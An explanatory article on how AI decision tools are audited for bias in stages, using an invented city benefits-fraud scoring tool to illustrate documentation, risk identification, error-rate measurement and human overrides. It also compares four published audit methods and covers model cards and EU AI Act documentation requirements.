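# How AI systems are audited for bias and risk in stages: documentation, risk identification, measurement of disparities and human use

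## What is a staged audit of an AI system?

An audit of an AI system is a structured examination against stated criteria that ends in a report. A staged audit does this in a fixed order. The auditor first gathers the documentation, then works out whom the system could harm and how, measures whether outcomes and errors differ between groups of people, and finally studies how staff act on the system's output. Companies and public bodies use AI systems to help decide who gets a job interview, a loan or a welfare payment. An audit is one of the few ways an outsider can check such a system for discrimination.

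Older fields define "audit" fairly strictly. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a general standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which an auditor obtains objective evidence and judges how far the audit criteria are met. The criteria are requirements, which may come from a law, a contract, a policy or an industry standard. A finding is the result of comparing the evidence with the criteria, and the auditee is the organisation being audited. Under this definition, "the tool should be fair" becomes a criterion only when someone turns it into a requirement that evidence could show the tool does not meet.

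People who work on AI use the word "audit" more loosely. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) count any empirical study that compares a system's performance with expected behaviour, if it is part of a wider effort to hold someone accountable. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) is stricter about external audits, which it says should reach a determination, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* distinguishes an audit, which uses standards from outside the firm, from the less rigorous assessment, which checks a firm against its own goals. By that definition, much internal "auditing" is assessment. For instance, the framework that Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed for companies in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* checks products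 against the company's own declared principles.

### Who does the auditing

Audits are usually classed as first-, second- or third-party. An organisation's own staff carry out a first-party audit, and a contractor it hires carries out a second-party audit. A third-party auditor belongs neither to the organisation that built the system nor to the deployer, the organisation that uses it to make or support decisions.

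An outside firm that the auditee pays could be called a first-, second- or third-party auditor, depending on the definition. In the ordinary sense it is a third party, because it belongs to neither the auditee nor the auditee's customer. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, classes it as second-party, because third-party auditors in its scheme have no contract with the auditee. ISO calls an audit done on behalf of the audited organisation first-party, and its typical second-party audit is a customer checking a supplier.

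The label "third-party audit" has caused disputes. The hiring-software company pymetrics marketed a study of its own product as a third-party audit, although it had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. *Who Audits the Auditors?* recounts that many researchers objected in an open letter. It seems more useful to ask who controls an audit than what to call it. In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) treats independence as a matter of degree, which depends on whether the developer or deployer controls which systems the auditor examines, what questions the auditor may ask and how much the public learns of the answers.

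Independent auditors usually have less access than internal ones. Raji and colleagues point out that internal auditors can look at training data and intermediate versions of a model, which companies often protect as trade secrets, while outsiders may have only the model's outputs. But companies seldom publish what their internal auditors find.

### Where the practice comes from

The earliest origin of the bias audit is discrimination testing. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier work that traces the first "audit studies" to government economists looking for racial discrimination in housing. In a paired test, two testers of different races, matched as closely as possible in income, manner and paperwork, ask about the same flat. A single pair proves little, but if landlords offer viewings to the white tester more often across several hundred pairs, race is the most likely explanation. Auditors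 can test software in a similar way by submitting two applications that differ in one respect and comparing the scores.

AI auditing took the paper trail and the concern with independence from financial auditing, which also offers a precedent for examining computer systems. According to Raji and colleagues, corporate auditors kept working by hand, "around the computer", when accounting systems became automated in the 1950s. After the Equity Funding fraud and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, both in the 1970s, companies built more controls into their accounting systems, and auditors increasingly had to examine the systems themselves.

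The practice of listing foreseeable failures before they happen comes from safety engineering. Makers of medical devices must keep a running file on each product's design, tests, changes and known hazards, so that an inspector can reconstruct how the device reached its current form.

### Why the audit covers a system in use

Aircraft makers have audited how components fit together since the 1960s. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, illustrate the need for such audits with the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Updated control software went into service without adequate review, and the pilots lacked training to counter its errors. Testing the software alone could not have revealed the gap in training. Aerospace certification therefore requires evidence from the level at which a fault arises, so a fault that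 arises from the whole system needs a test of the whole system.

Davis and colleagues cite a count in which more than 57% of the measures proposed for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. Yet a model that helps make decisions about people typically produces a number, and its effect on them depends on the cut-off the deployer chooses, the screen that shows the number to staff, and whether those staff have the time and authority to disagree. The risk also depends on the model's purpose. An algorithm that picks out cats in photographs carries little risk, but Raji and colleagues observe that the same algorithm has a very different risk profile once a hospital uses it to find tumours.

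Model tests are still useful because they are easy to repeat, and before launch there may be little else to examine. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) distinguishes audits before deployment, which test a system under expected use, from audits after deployment, which examine how it has behaved. Auditors can observe staff making real decisions with the tool only after deployment.

### One tool, stage by stage

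In an invented example, a city's benefits office receives 10,000 applications for housing support a year. A vendor has sold the city a model that gives each application a score from 0 to 100, meant to reflect the chance that the applicant is claiming more than the rules allow. The model flags every application that scores 70 or more. A caseworker then either opens an investigation, which delays payment for six weeks, or releases the money. The auditor is a research institute that belongs to neither the vendor nor the city.

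In the documentation stage, the institute asks for the vendor's model card (a short structured document on the model's purpose, data and performance), the contract, the instructions to caseworkers and the record of changes. It uses these documents and interviews to draw a system map, which shows how the model, the software around it and the decision process fit together. The institute finds that the vendor trained the model on past investigations, which caseworkers had chosen partly on tip-offs, so the training data are not a random sample of applicants. It also finds that the city lowered the cut-off from 80 to 70 last spring. The vendor's documents do not mention this change, so any performance figures in the model card apply to the tool as it ran before then.

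The next stage is risk identification. The institute asks tenants' groups and caseworkers, as well as engineers, who could be harmed. An applicant whom the tool wrongly flags waits six weeks and may miss the rent. An overstated claim that the tool misses costs the city money. One caseworker mentions that the model adds points when an applicant's name is spelled differently in two public records. This often happens to people whose names come from another alphabet, many of whom belong to one ethnic minority. The institute now has two specific things to measure: whether the tool flags members of this minority more often than other applicants, and whether it wrongly flags them more often.

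**Outcome and error measurement.** A protected group consists of people who share a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. Call the city's ethnic majority group A, with 8,000 applications, and the minority group B, with 2,000. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome. Here the favourable outcome is to escape a flag, which is easy to get backwards. The tool flags 1,600 applications from group A and 800 from group B, so the selection rates are 80% and 60%. (American auditors often judge such a gap by the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb based on the ratio of the two rates.)

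The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted thing is true, in this case the share whose claims really are overstated. A city that investigates only flagged applications cannot know it. Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that a separate team later checks all 10,000 files and makes no mistakes. It finds 720 overstated claims in group A and 280 in group B, which gives base rates of 9% and 14%. For both groups together the results look like this:

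| | Claim overstated | Claim correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 600 (true positives) | 1,800 (false positives) | 2,400 |
| **Not flagged** | 400 (false negatives) | 7,200 (true negatives) | 7,600 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

A false positive is a correct claim that the tool flags, and a false negative is an overstated claim that it misses. Three rates follow, each with its own denominator:

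- The false positive rate is the share wrongly flagged among people whose claims are correct: 1,800 / 9,000 = 20%.
- The false negative rate is the share missed among people whose claims are overstated: 400 / 1,000 = 40%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people whose claims are overstated: 600 / 2,400 = 25%.

Most misunderstandings start with the denominators. The vendor can truthfully report that the tool leaves 80% of honest applicants alone, while a tenants' group can truthfully reply that three flags in four are wrong. Positive predictive value also changes with the base rate, even if the tool doesn't. If only 5% of claims were overstated, and the tool still caught the same share of overstated claims and flagged the same share of correct ones, it would flag 300 overstated claims and 1,900 correct ones, and its positive predictive value would drop to about 14%. Overall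 accuracy is the least helpful measure, because the tool classifies 7,800 of 10,000 applications correctly, whereas a tool that never flagged anyone would get 9,000 right.

**Human use.** Caseworkers opened investigations on 2,280 of the 2,400 flagged applications and released the other 120. Each release is an override, a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. The 5% override rate may reflect rubber-stamping, but high agreement alone does not establish automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should correct it. To establish that, the institute has to find files in which the evidence contradicted the flag and check how the caseworkers handled them. It also splits the overrides by group. Caseworkers released 112 of group A's flagged applications (7%) and 8 of group B's (1%), which slightly widened the gap the tool had created between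 the groups.

**Report.** The institute compares its findings with the criteria and recommends changes. Bogen asks auditors to disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined, and to set the threshold for concern before they run a test. A report that left out the cut-off of 70 would be useless after the next adjustment, and an auditor who picks the threshold after seeing the results of 80% and 60% can choose whether the tool passes. The report should also record what the city declined to provide and any findings it disputes.

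### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The size of the gap between groups A and B does not by itself determine whether the gap is unlawful. US discrimination law distinguishes two kinds of case.

Disparate treatment means using the protected characteristic itself. The city would be doing this if the model took ethnicity as an input and raised the score for group B, or if caseworkers released files because the applicants belonged to group A. An auditor can check the list of inputs for the characteristic, or resubmit an application with only that characteristic changed, much as the housing testers did.

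Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule has unequal effects on different groups. The rule that assigns points for mismatched spelling applies to everyone and doesn't use ethnicity, but it mostly affects group B. Deleting ethnicity from the model's inputs would not change this. It could also hide the problem, because the auditor needs to know which applicants belong to group B to detect the effect.

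A disparate-impact case requires more than an unequal effect. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency for job discrimination, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question under civil rights law is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, sets out the steps that employment cases have traditionally followed. The plaintiff first shows that a specific policy causes a significant statistical disparity. The employer answers that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. To win, the plaintiff must then show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. With the benefits tool, the city might answer that spelling mismatches do predict overstated claims, and a challenger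 might reply that matching records by date of birth works as well without disadvantaging group B.

The federal government is now retreating from this doctrine. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. Knappenberger reports that the office reads the law as forbidding only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and presumes that selection procedures are job-related. Disparate impact would then be only a way of inferring intent. The EEOC has since moved to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and the Federal Trade Commission has given up disparate-impact cases entirely, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The opinion does not bind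 the courts, and Burrows, writing in September, still includes the disparate-impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act among the few existing tools against discriminatory hiring software. An auditor who reports a gap like the one between groups A and B therefore has to name the criterion it breaches and say whether that criterion comes from a statute or from a standard the city set for itself.

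## Which stages do the main audit methods prescribe?

Some published audit methods divide the work differently from the research institute in the benefits example, largely because they were written for different auditors, such as a company's own staff, a data protection inspector or an outside firm that certifies compliance with a law. Four published methods are detailed enough to show who does what at each stage and which document is passed to the next.

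### SMACTR

Raji and colleagues designed SMACTR for a company's own auditors, who work alongside its engineers before a product launches. The name abbreviates its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

In the scoping stage, the product team hands over its requirements document and a statement of the principles it has agreed to follow. Before examining the system in any depth, the auditors write an ethical review of its intended use and a social impact assessment, which estimates how severe the possible harms would be. In the mapping stage, the auditors record who is responsible for each part, diagram the system and its development process, and interview the engineers. They also begin a failure analysis, listing the ways the product could fail and ranking them to decide what to test first.

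In the artifact collection stage, the auditors check that the engineers have produced the documents they should have, chiefly model cards and datasheets, the equivalent of model cards for datasets. If a document is missing, the auditors can have the team write it or write it themselves. They start testing only after this check. They give the system inputs chosen to provoke the failures they listed earlier, and update the failure analysis with the results. They rate each risk high, middle or low by combining its likelihood, which they estimate from the tests, with its severity, which they take from the earlier assessments and interviews. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the company's principles and write a plan with the engineers for reducing the risks. The auditors then write a summary report, backed by a file of all the documents.

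Raji and colleagues illustrate these stages with an invented photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. During mapping, the auditors see that the booth will not work for people who express emotion differently, including some autistic people and people from cultures with other norms about smiling. The datasheet shows that nearly 78% of the people in the training images are 45 or younger. In tests, the booth performs worse for some underrepresented groups, and the plan is to retrain the model on more varied faces and let customers choose whether to turn on the smile trigger. Another invented product, a tool for screening reports of child abuse, reaches the last stage with such serious risks that the company may cancel it. Both cases are hypothetical, so they explain the method but are not evidence that it works.

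SMACTR depends on engineers answering questions and sharing their files, so outside auditors have tended to borrow parts of it rather than use all of it. The outside auditors in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) had only part of the social network's source code and no access to its engineers. The paper presents its method as a complement to SMACTR. When a company withholds access to its staff and settings, mapping and artifact collection yield an inventory of dead ends, which is one of the method's products.

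### The end-to-end socio-technical audit

*Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023) sets out a socio-technical method for auditing a system in the setting where it runs, which means that the auditor examines the people and organisations around the software as well as the software itself. Most of the audit concerns what happens before the model runs and after it produces its output.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, commissioned the checklist through its pool of outside experts at the Spanish authority's initiative. Galdon Clavell submitted it in January 2023, and the Board published it in 2024. The checklist is not the Board's official position. The Board states on its project page, *AI Auditing*, that external contractors prepared the material and that it expresses their views.

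The audit starts with a model card, for which the development team supplies the information. The auditor notes which supporting documents exist, such as an impact assessment or a data-sharing agreement, and the team has to justify any gaps. The auditor drafts a system map from the card, and the developers correct and complete it. The auditor then checks where bias can enter, from initial data collection to the effect of the decisions on the world, and works out which tests are worth running.

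To test for bias, the auditor defines the protected groups, examines the training data, checks outputs against a benchmark and calculates fairness measures. The auditor then discusses any inconsistencies with the developers. An optional adversarial audit can follow once the system is in use. The auditor independently collects data on the system's effects, and can also use it to check whether the information the developers gave earlier was complete and accurate.

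The auditor writes up to three kinds of report. An internal report lists the problems found and the steps the auditee has taken or could take to fix them. The auditee does not have to publish it. The public report describes the system, the method and the improvements, and must propose how often and with which measures to audit again. Periodic reports then show whether the auditee has kept testing and correcting the system. Because the public report comes at the end of the audit, its readers may learn more about the repaired system than about the original problem.

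### The criterion audit

In a criterion audit, an outside auditor determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* sets out the procedure, which Khoa Lam and five co-authors modelled on financial auditing. All six work for a company that has used the procedure since 2022 to audit hiring software under a New York City law, so they know the practice first-hand. They disclose their commercial interest in its spread.

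The work begins with turning the law into criteria that can be tested against evidence. New York's law explicitly requires only one analysis, a calculation of disparate impact. Lam and colleagues derived eight criteria for that calculation and added three on governance and three on risk assessment, because they doubt that a company can do the calculation rigorously if it has not thought about its risks. One requirement is that whoever is accountable for bias in the company must have influence over product changes.

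The auditor first learns how the system works, through a questionnaire or interviews. The auditee then submits documents as evidence for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion, asking for more evidence if it is insufficient. The auditor then verifies the evidence, for example by reading communication logs or watching the auditee repeat a calculation. The auditor publishes a report stating whether the system met each criterion and whether it passed overall. The auditee may read the report before publication, but only to point out factual errors and material omissions. Finally, a certificate records the outcome.

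In Lam and colleagues' version, the auditee runs the bias tests and the auditor checks them. They argue that this is more efficient for companies with many algorithms, and that auditors who ran the tests themselves could not judge them independently. They concede that testing by the auditor may guard better against rubber-stamping. In the benefits example, the city would calculate the selection rates of 80% and 60% itself, and the audit would depend heavily on how hard the institute questioned the city's choice of data.

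### The Carnegie Mellon framework and its trials

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) calls its method assurance rather than audit. The distinction comes from accounting, where an audit checks whether a firm's statements are accurate and assurance also examines the processes that produced them. According to the paper, an AI audit mainly looks for faults in a system's outcomes after deployment, while assurance also examines the process, continues throughout development and aims at improvement.

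Audit terminology is far from settled. Lam and colleagues use "assurance" for the confidence that an independent verdict gives outsiders, and in SMACTR, "audit" refers to a method that covers the development process. The Carnegie Mellon method is also an audit in the ordinary sense of the word.

The assessor first identifies named people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of the communities that the system affects. A responsibility matrix, which maps roles to stages of development, shows whom to question most closely on which topics. The assessor interviews these people and collects data, code, models and documentation, then uses this evidence to fill in a maturity matrix. This is a grading table with 41 subcategories, ranging from the system's purpose to the plan for switching it off if it does harm. Each subcategory gets one grade for process,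 based on the interviews, and one for outcomes, based on the collected material. The grades are Lagging, Basic, Intermediate and Industry-Leading.

The weakest grade determines the overall rating, so excellent data handling can't make up for a missing appeals procedure. If the assessor lacks the access to grade even one subcategory, the system is rated "inadequate access". Otherwise, a single Lagging grade means the system falls short of baseline expectations, and a single Basic grade keeps it from the top rating. The overall rating does not distinguish a system with one serious gap from one with thirty, so a reader has to consult the table of grades. For each low grade, the report recommends the steps the matrix lists for the next level up.

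Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two real systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. One was a private company's tool for tagging business documents, which was already out of service. They interviewed four people, none of them an end-user. The interviews indicated that managers had pushed for the tool because they wanted to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. The team had not adequately consulted the intended users, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for".

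The other system, a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, was still being tested. The seven interviewees included three end-users. One of them wanted concrete information about the model's downstream effects but had no way to get it. Three successive teams had developed the model, and knowledge of the early decisions was lost when people left.

These findings suggest that the interviews reveal organisational problems. The trials provide very little evidence about whether the framework detects bias, because the researchers collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system. They therefore could not fill in the outcomes half of the matrix, and under the framework's rules both systems would presumably have rated "inadequate access". The document-tagging interviews had also helped to shape the matrix, so only the housing tool offered a fairly independent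 test. The researchers interviewed no housing applicants, and an end-user doubted that applicants would understand the questions.

Kim and colleagues also interviewed six experts, found through professional contacts and referrals. The experts judged the framework after a presentation of about ten minutes and did not use it themselves. Most considered it sound and easy to learn. One found it too high-level, another thought it less applicable to general-purpose AI, and a third could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory and write that researchers would need a randomised study following organisations over several years to establish effectiveness.

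### What the order achieves and when auditors go back

| | SMACTR | End-to-end socio-technical audit | Criterion audit | Carnegie Mellon framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Auditor** | The company's own staff | An auditor working with the developers | An independent outside firm | Outside specialists |
| **Timing** | During development, before launch | On an existing system, with follow-ups | When a law or standard calls for it | Ideally after each stage of development |
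| **First document** | Product requirements and principles | Model card | Criteria derived from the law | List of people in each role |
| **Who runs the bias tests** | The auditors | The auditors | Usually the auditee | Usually the developers; the assessor grades the evidence |
| **Final product** | Summary report and joint plan | Internal, public and periodic reports | Published opinion and certificate | Rating from 1 to 4, with recommendations |
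| **Who proposes fixes** | Auditors and engineers together | The auditors | Nobody, as part of the audit | The assessor, from the matrix |

All four methods have auditors understand the system before they judge its results. An auditor who started with measurements would tend to calculate whatever the available data allowed. Without its documents and interviews, the institute in the benefits example might have tested an outdated version of the tool or overlooked group B.

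A fixed order may also make the findings harder to dismiss. Raji and colleagues cite surveys of tax compliance in several countries, which found that a fixed and vetted audit method is one of the most effective ways to persuade companies to respect the results. The comparison is loose because most AI auditors, unlike tax authorities, can't compel companies to do anything.

Auditors often have to return to an earlier stage. SMACTR includes one such return, because test results change the failure analysis. In a hiring example from Lam and colleagues, a risk assessment shows that the software spreads candidates over several pages and that recruiters are much more likely to contact those on the first page. Whoever checks the impact ratios then has to reconsider which outcome counts as favourable, since a place on the first page may matter more than a good score. In the benefits example, the institute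 might notice during measurement that wrong flags in group B cluster among paper applications, which a contractor types in. If the system map leaves out the contractor, the institute has to redraw it and ask whom typing errors could harm before it tests further.

Auditors cannot always examine every stage of a system's development. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) describes two trials of its own method. One concerned a supplier's system that recommends settings for a safety component. It was close to market, and the auditors could no longer get the actual data or all the models from its development. The other concerned the vision software of a care robot for elderly people, an early research project that had not yet produced enough material on its data and models to audit. Benbouzid and colleagues therefore chart the "audit coverage", marking which stages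 they examined, which they considered irrelevant and which they could not examine. Including such a chart in a report at least keeps readers from assuming that an unexamined stage had no problems.

Benbouzid and colleagues conclude that auditors should start early and audit continuously. For the safety component, they recommend logging which settings the engineers choose and shuffling the ranked list to see whether the engineers rely on it too much. Both measures produce evidence only for a later round of auditing. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) adds that when an external audit comes after deployment, harm may spread before remedies arrive.

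### Verdict or advice

Some outside auditors give advice instead of the pass-or-fail verdict that Lam and colleagues call for. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024) describes how an outside firm audited the drug company AstraZeneca in late 2021, with the company's internal audit department coordinating the work. The audit assessed how far AstraZeneca had adopted its own ethics principles, which went beyond existing law, and was intended for the company's decision-makers.

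Audit methods disagree partly because audits serve different purposes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists several, including testing compliance with regulations, certifying a technology and monitoring an organisation's internal practices. Certification requires a verdict, but a company that wants to improve its internal practices may learn more from advice.

A verdict needs a threshold, and often nobody has set one. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how close to parity a system must come, but can only suggest that the field develop tolerable-risk limits like those in safety engineering. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditing has no accepted set of outcomes comparable to the four types of opinion in financial auditing, one of which lets the auditor explain why no opinion is possible. New York's law does not require a hiring tool to pass its audit.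 Without an agreed threshold, an auditor who passes a system is mostly giving their own view of what is acceptable, and a detailed finding is probably more honest.

Auditors also disagree about whether to propose fixes. Galdon Clavell writes that algorithmic auditors, unlike financial ones, propose solutions, monitor their implementation and report on the results. Benbouzid and colleagues likewise want the auditor to make sure the auditee carries out the recommendations before the next round. The practical argument for this is that the auditor often understands the fault better than anyone else by then.

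An auditor who designs a remedy and returns a year later to assess it is judging their own work, and has a reason to find that it succeeded. This objection follows from Lam and colleagues' concern about auditors who run the tests. The Carnegie Mellon framework reduces the risk somewhat, because its recommendations come from a published grading table and leave the design of the remedy to the company. For an audit that outsiders will rely on, it seems safer to have someone else assess any remedy the auditor designed. The concern matters less for SMACTR, whose auditors work for the company and do not claim to be independent of it.

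### Whether the system should exist

According to Galdon Clavell, every audit is limited because it starts from an existing system and so does not prompt anyone to ask whether the system should exist. The checklist partly addresses this question, since it covers whether anyone compared the AI with other options and recorded the reasons for abandoning the old way of working. But a team can write these reasons after making the decision.

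Earlier audits have more room to question whether a system should exist. A SMACTR audit can end in cancellation because it takes place before launch. The Carnegie Mellon framework grades a system's purpose and the alternatives to it, ideally before anyone builds it. Kim and colleagues believe that a review at that point would have made the document-tagging tool's failure less costly, which is plausible but easy to say in hindsight. A criterion audit considers whether a system should exist only if the underlying law or standard addresses that question.

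An auditor who arrives after the city has bought its benefits tool can still answer part of the question by comparing the tool with random selection. Of the 2,400 applications the tool selects for investigation, 600 contain overstated claims and 1,800 are correct. If the city picked the same number at random, it would expect to find 240 overstated claims and 2,160 correct ones. The tool is therefore better than chance at choosing whom to investigate. It is up to the city's elected council to decide whether to score everyone who asks for housing support, and the council might also want to know how many overstated claims a clearer application form would prevent.

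## What must the documentation tell an auditor?

An auditor should be able to tell from the documents which version of a tool is in use, what its makers built it for and how well it worked when they tested it. The auditee or its supplier wrote most of these documents, so the auditor also has to decide how much to trust them.

### The model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with every model they release. Until then, people who used someone else's model often learned about its errors only when it failed in use.

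The card has nine sections. The "Model details" section covers who built the model, when they built it, which version it is and where to send questions. The "Intended use" section lists the uses and users the developers had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea of listing out-of-scope uses from the warning labels on food and toys.

The factors section lists whatever might change how well the model works, which may include groups of people, instruments such as cameras, or surroundings such as dim light. Developers name the factors they consider relevant, then the ones they tested, and explain any difference. This helps an auditor because a developer who calls skin type relevant but reports results only by age has disclosed a gap in the testing.

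The metrics section gives the performance measures, the cut-off and the reasons for choosing the measures. For a tool that sorts people into two classes, Mitchell and colleagues recommend four error rates: the false positive, false negative, false discovery and false omission rates. The false discovery rate is the share of flags that are wrong. It equals one minus the positive predictive value, or 75% in the benefits example. The false omission rate is the share of unflagged cases that the tool should have flagged, or about 5% (400 / 7,600). Developers should report all four and say which they prioritized, since operators of a surveillance system worry about misses, while the people under surveillance worry about false alarms.

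Two further sections describe the evaluation data and the training data. Mitchell and colleagues accept less detail on training data, which may be confidential, but still want to know how groups are distributed in it. The quantitative analyses give results for each factor and for combinations of factors. A 1976 lawsuit against General Motors shows why combinations matter. The women the company hired for its offices were white and the Black workers in its factories were men, but the judges reasoned that a company with many women and many Black workers could not be discriminating against Black women.

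The section on ethical considerations covers sensitive data, possible harms and what the developers did about them. The last section, caveats and recommendations, is for anything left over, such as a group that was absent from the test data.

Mitchell and colleagues filled in two model cards as examples. The first, for a smile detector, reports a much higher false discovery rate for older men than for other groups, and records that the test data had no labels for race or skin type. The second compares two versions of a tool that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better, so an auditor needs the card for the version being audited.

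### What the European checklist adds

In *Proposal for AI leaflets*, Galdon Clavell (2024) criticises model cards for covering only the model. An organisation that buys a model may use it for purposes its developer did not foresee, or on data the developer never tested. The European audit checklist therefore uses an expanded model card, and the leaflet proposal defines the card's entries.

The entry on human roles describes what staff do with the output and how they approve or reject it, and gives statistics on the effect of their involvement. Mitchell and colleagues' model card names the intended users but has no section for what those users did. Decision variables are the information the model uses. A developer who can't disclose all of them should at least name those that most influence the output, and any that are protected characteristics or might act as proxies for them.

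Impact rates, such as the selection rate, show how the system treats each group. If a group's share of favourable outcomes is smaller than its share of the population, the developer has to justify the difference. The entries on redress explain how people can have a decision reviewed, how many requested a review and how many decisions changed. Few other entries show as much about errors that affected people have already noticed.

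Galdon Clavell's table of supporting documents lists each one as available, unavailable or not applicable. An auditor can therefore tell whether a project without ethics approval did not seek it or did not need it.

### Datasheets and the system map

A datasheet describes a dataset's characteristics, how its makers collected and processed the data, and why they are using it, according to *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024). The name comes from the electronics industry, where manufacturers publish each component's performance under test conditions. Mitchell and colleagues also expect the data documentation to cover who labelled the data, what instructions and pay the labellers received, and how often they agreed.

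Labels need particular attention in tools that judge people. The benefits model learned from past investigations in which caseworkers decided whether a claim was "overstated". If caseworkers searched some files more thoroughly than others, they would have found more overstated claims in those files, and the model would have learned which files they searched most thoroughly. The datasheet should state how the city chose the files, what counted as an overstated claim and how often two caseworkers agreed about the same file.

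The system map has three levels, which Galdon Clavell calls the model, the system and the process. The model is the trained algorithm, the system is all the technology around it, and the process is everything that happens to a piece of work from its arrival through the decision to the use of that decision. In the benefits example, the model turns an application into a score. The system includes the software that matches applications with public records, the cut-off of 70 and the caseworker's screen. The process starts when someone fills in a form and ends when the money arrives or the six-week delay begins.

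Drawing the levels separately shows who can change each part. The vendor controls the model, but the city moved the cut-off, and only the city can shorten the delay. Auditors using the checklist look at whether the contract for each stage assigns responsibility for personal data. They also look for any defined thresholds for interpreting the results and any requirements for the staff who supervise the tool.

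### A card for the benefits tool

Here is a short version of the card that the research institute might complete for the city's tool:

| Entry | What the institute could fill in | Question for a later stage |
|---|---|---|
| **Version** | Version 3.2; the city lowered the cut-off from 80 to 70 last spring | Did anyone test the tool again? |
| **Intended use** | Choosing applications to investigate; automatic refusal is out of scope | For whom is a six-week delay as bad as a refusal? |
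| **Training data** | Past investigations, some of which began with a tip-off | Whom do people tend to report? |
| **Decision variables** | The vendor names 6 of 31, including "record consistency" | What does this measure, and could it stand in for ethnicity? |
| **Metrics** | Accuracy of 83% at a cut-off of 80 | What are the error rates at 70? |
| **Impact rates** | Blank | What are the selection rates for groups A and B? |
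| **Human roles** | "A caseworker reviews each flag" | How often do caseworkers override a flag, and on what evidence? |
| **Redress** | Applicants may complain; the city keeps no count | How many wrongly flagged applicants got their money sooner by complaining? |
| **Missing documents** | No data protection impact assessment, and no reason given | Has the city considered the risks to applicants at all? |

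The auditor takes the questions about delays, tip-offs and "record consistency" to the risk identification stage, where a caseworker's remark about mismatched spellings will explain the vague variable name. The documentation leaves impact rates blank, so the auditor will need to measure them. The entry on human roles gives the auditor a starting point for observing caseworkers.

The accuracy figure is close to useless, although it looks like the most reliable entry. It predates the new cut-off and comes from past investigations, where overstated claims are presumably more common than among all applicants.

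### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act legally requires much of this documentation for high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit and public benefits. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the documentation must exist before the system goes on the market or into service, be up to date and show that the system complies with the Act. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

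The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the documentation's minimum contents under nine headings. Several items match the model card, including the intended purpose, the version and the accuracy for specific groups of people. Beyond these, the provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, must explain its main design choices and assumptions, what the system is designed to optimise and any trade-offs it made to meet the law. It must supply datasheets on where the training data came from and how it selected, labelled and cleaned them. It must also describe the tests, including measures of potentially discriminatory impacts, and attach the test logs and reports. The people responsible must date and sign the reports, so an auditor knows whom to question.

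The documentation also covers the risk management system, the human oversight the AI system needs, the technical standards the provider applied and a plan for monitoring performance after sale.

This is a demanding list, but it would not cover everything the institute wants to know. Annex IV covers changes that the provider makes during the system's life, so on that wording the documentation need not include the city's decision to lower the cut-off. The annex also has no entry for appeals and their outcomes. Article 11 names public authorities and the bodies that certify compliance as the readers of the documentation, so an independent research institute would probably still have to ask the vendor or the city for a copy.

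### How complete published documentation is

Most of the evidence on model cards comes from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 74,970 of its model repositories as they stood in October 2022. Only 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A keyword search found a training section in 74.3% of the cards, a limitations section in only 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%. Developers who reported results tended to give a single figure for the whole test set, which can hide errors that fall mainly on one group.

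Popular open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, now nearly always have a model card. In January 2026, Chae, Kim and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded of these models for *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) and found cards for 498. Only 376 models had any fields specific to safety, and only 183 had documentation containing a keyword related to harmful bias or homogenisation.

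In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) also graded the depth of the documentation they found. In a sample of 100 Hugging Face cards, over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics. About 60% covered bias and fairness, often superficially. Developers put usage information under 97 different headings, so keyword searches may well miss some of it.

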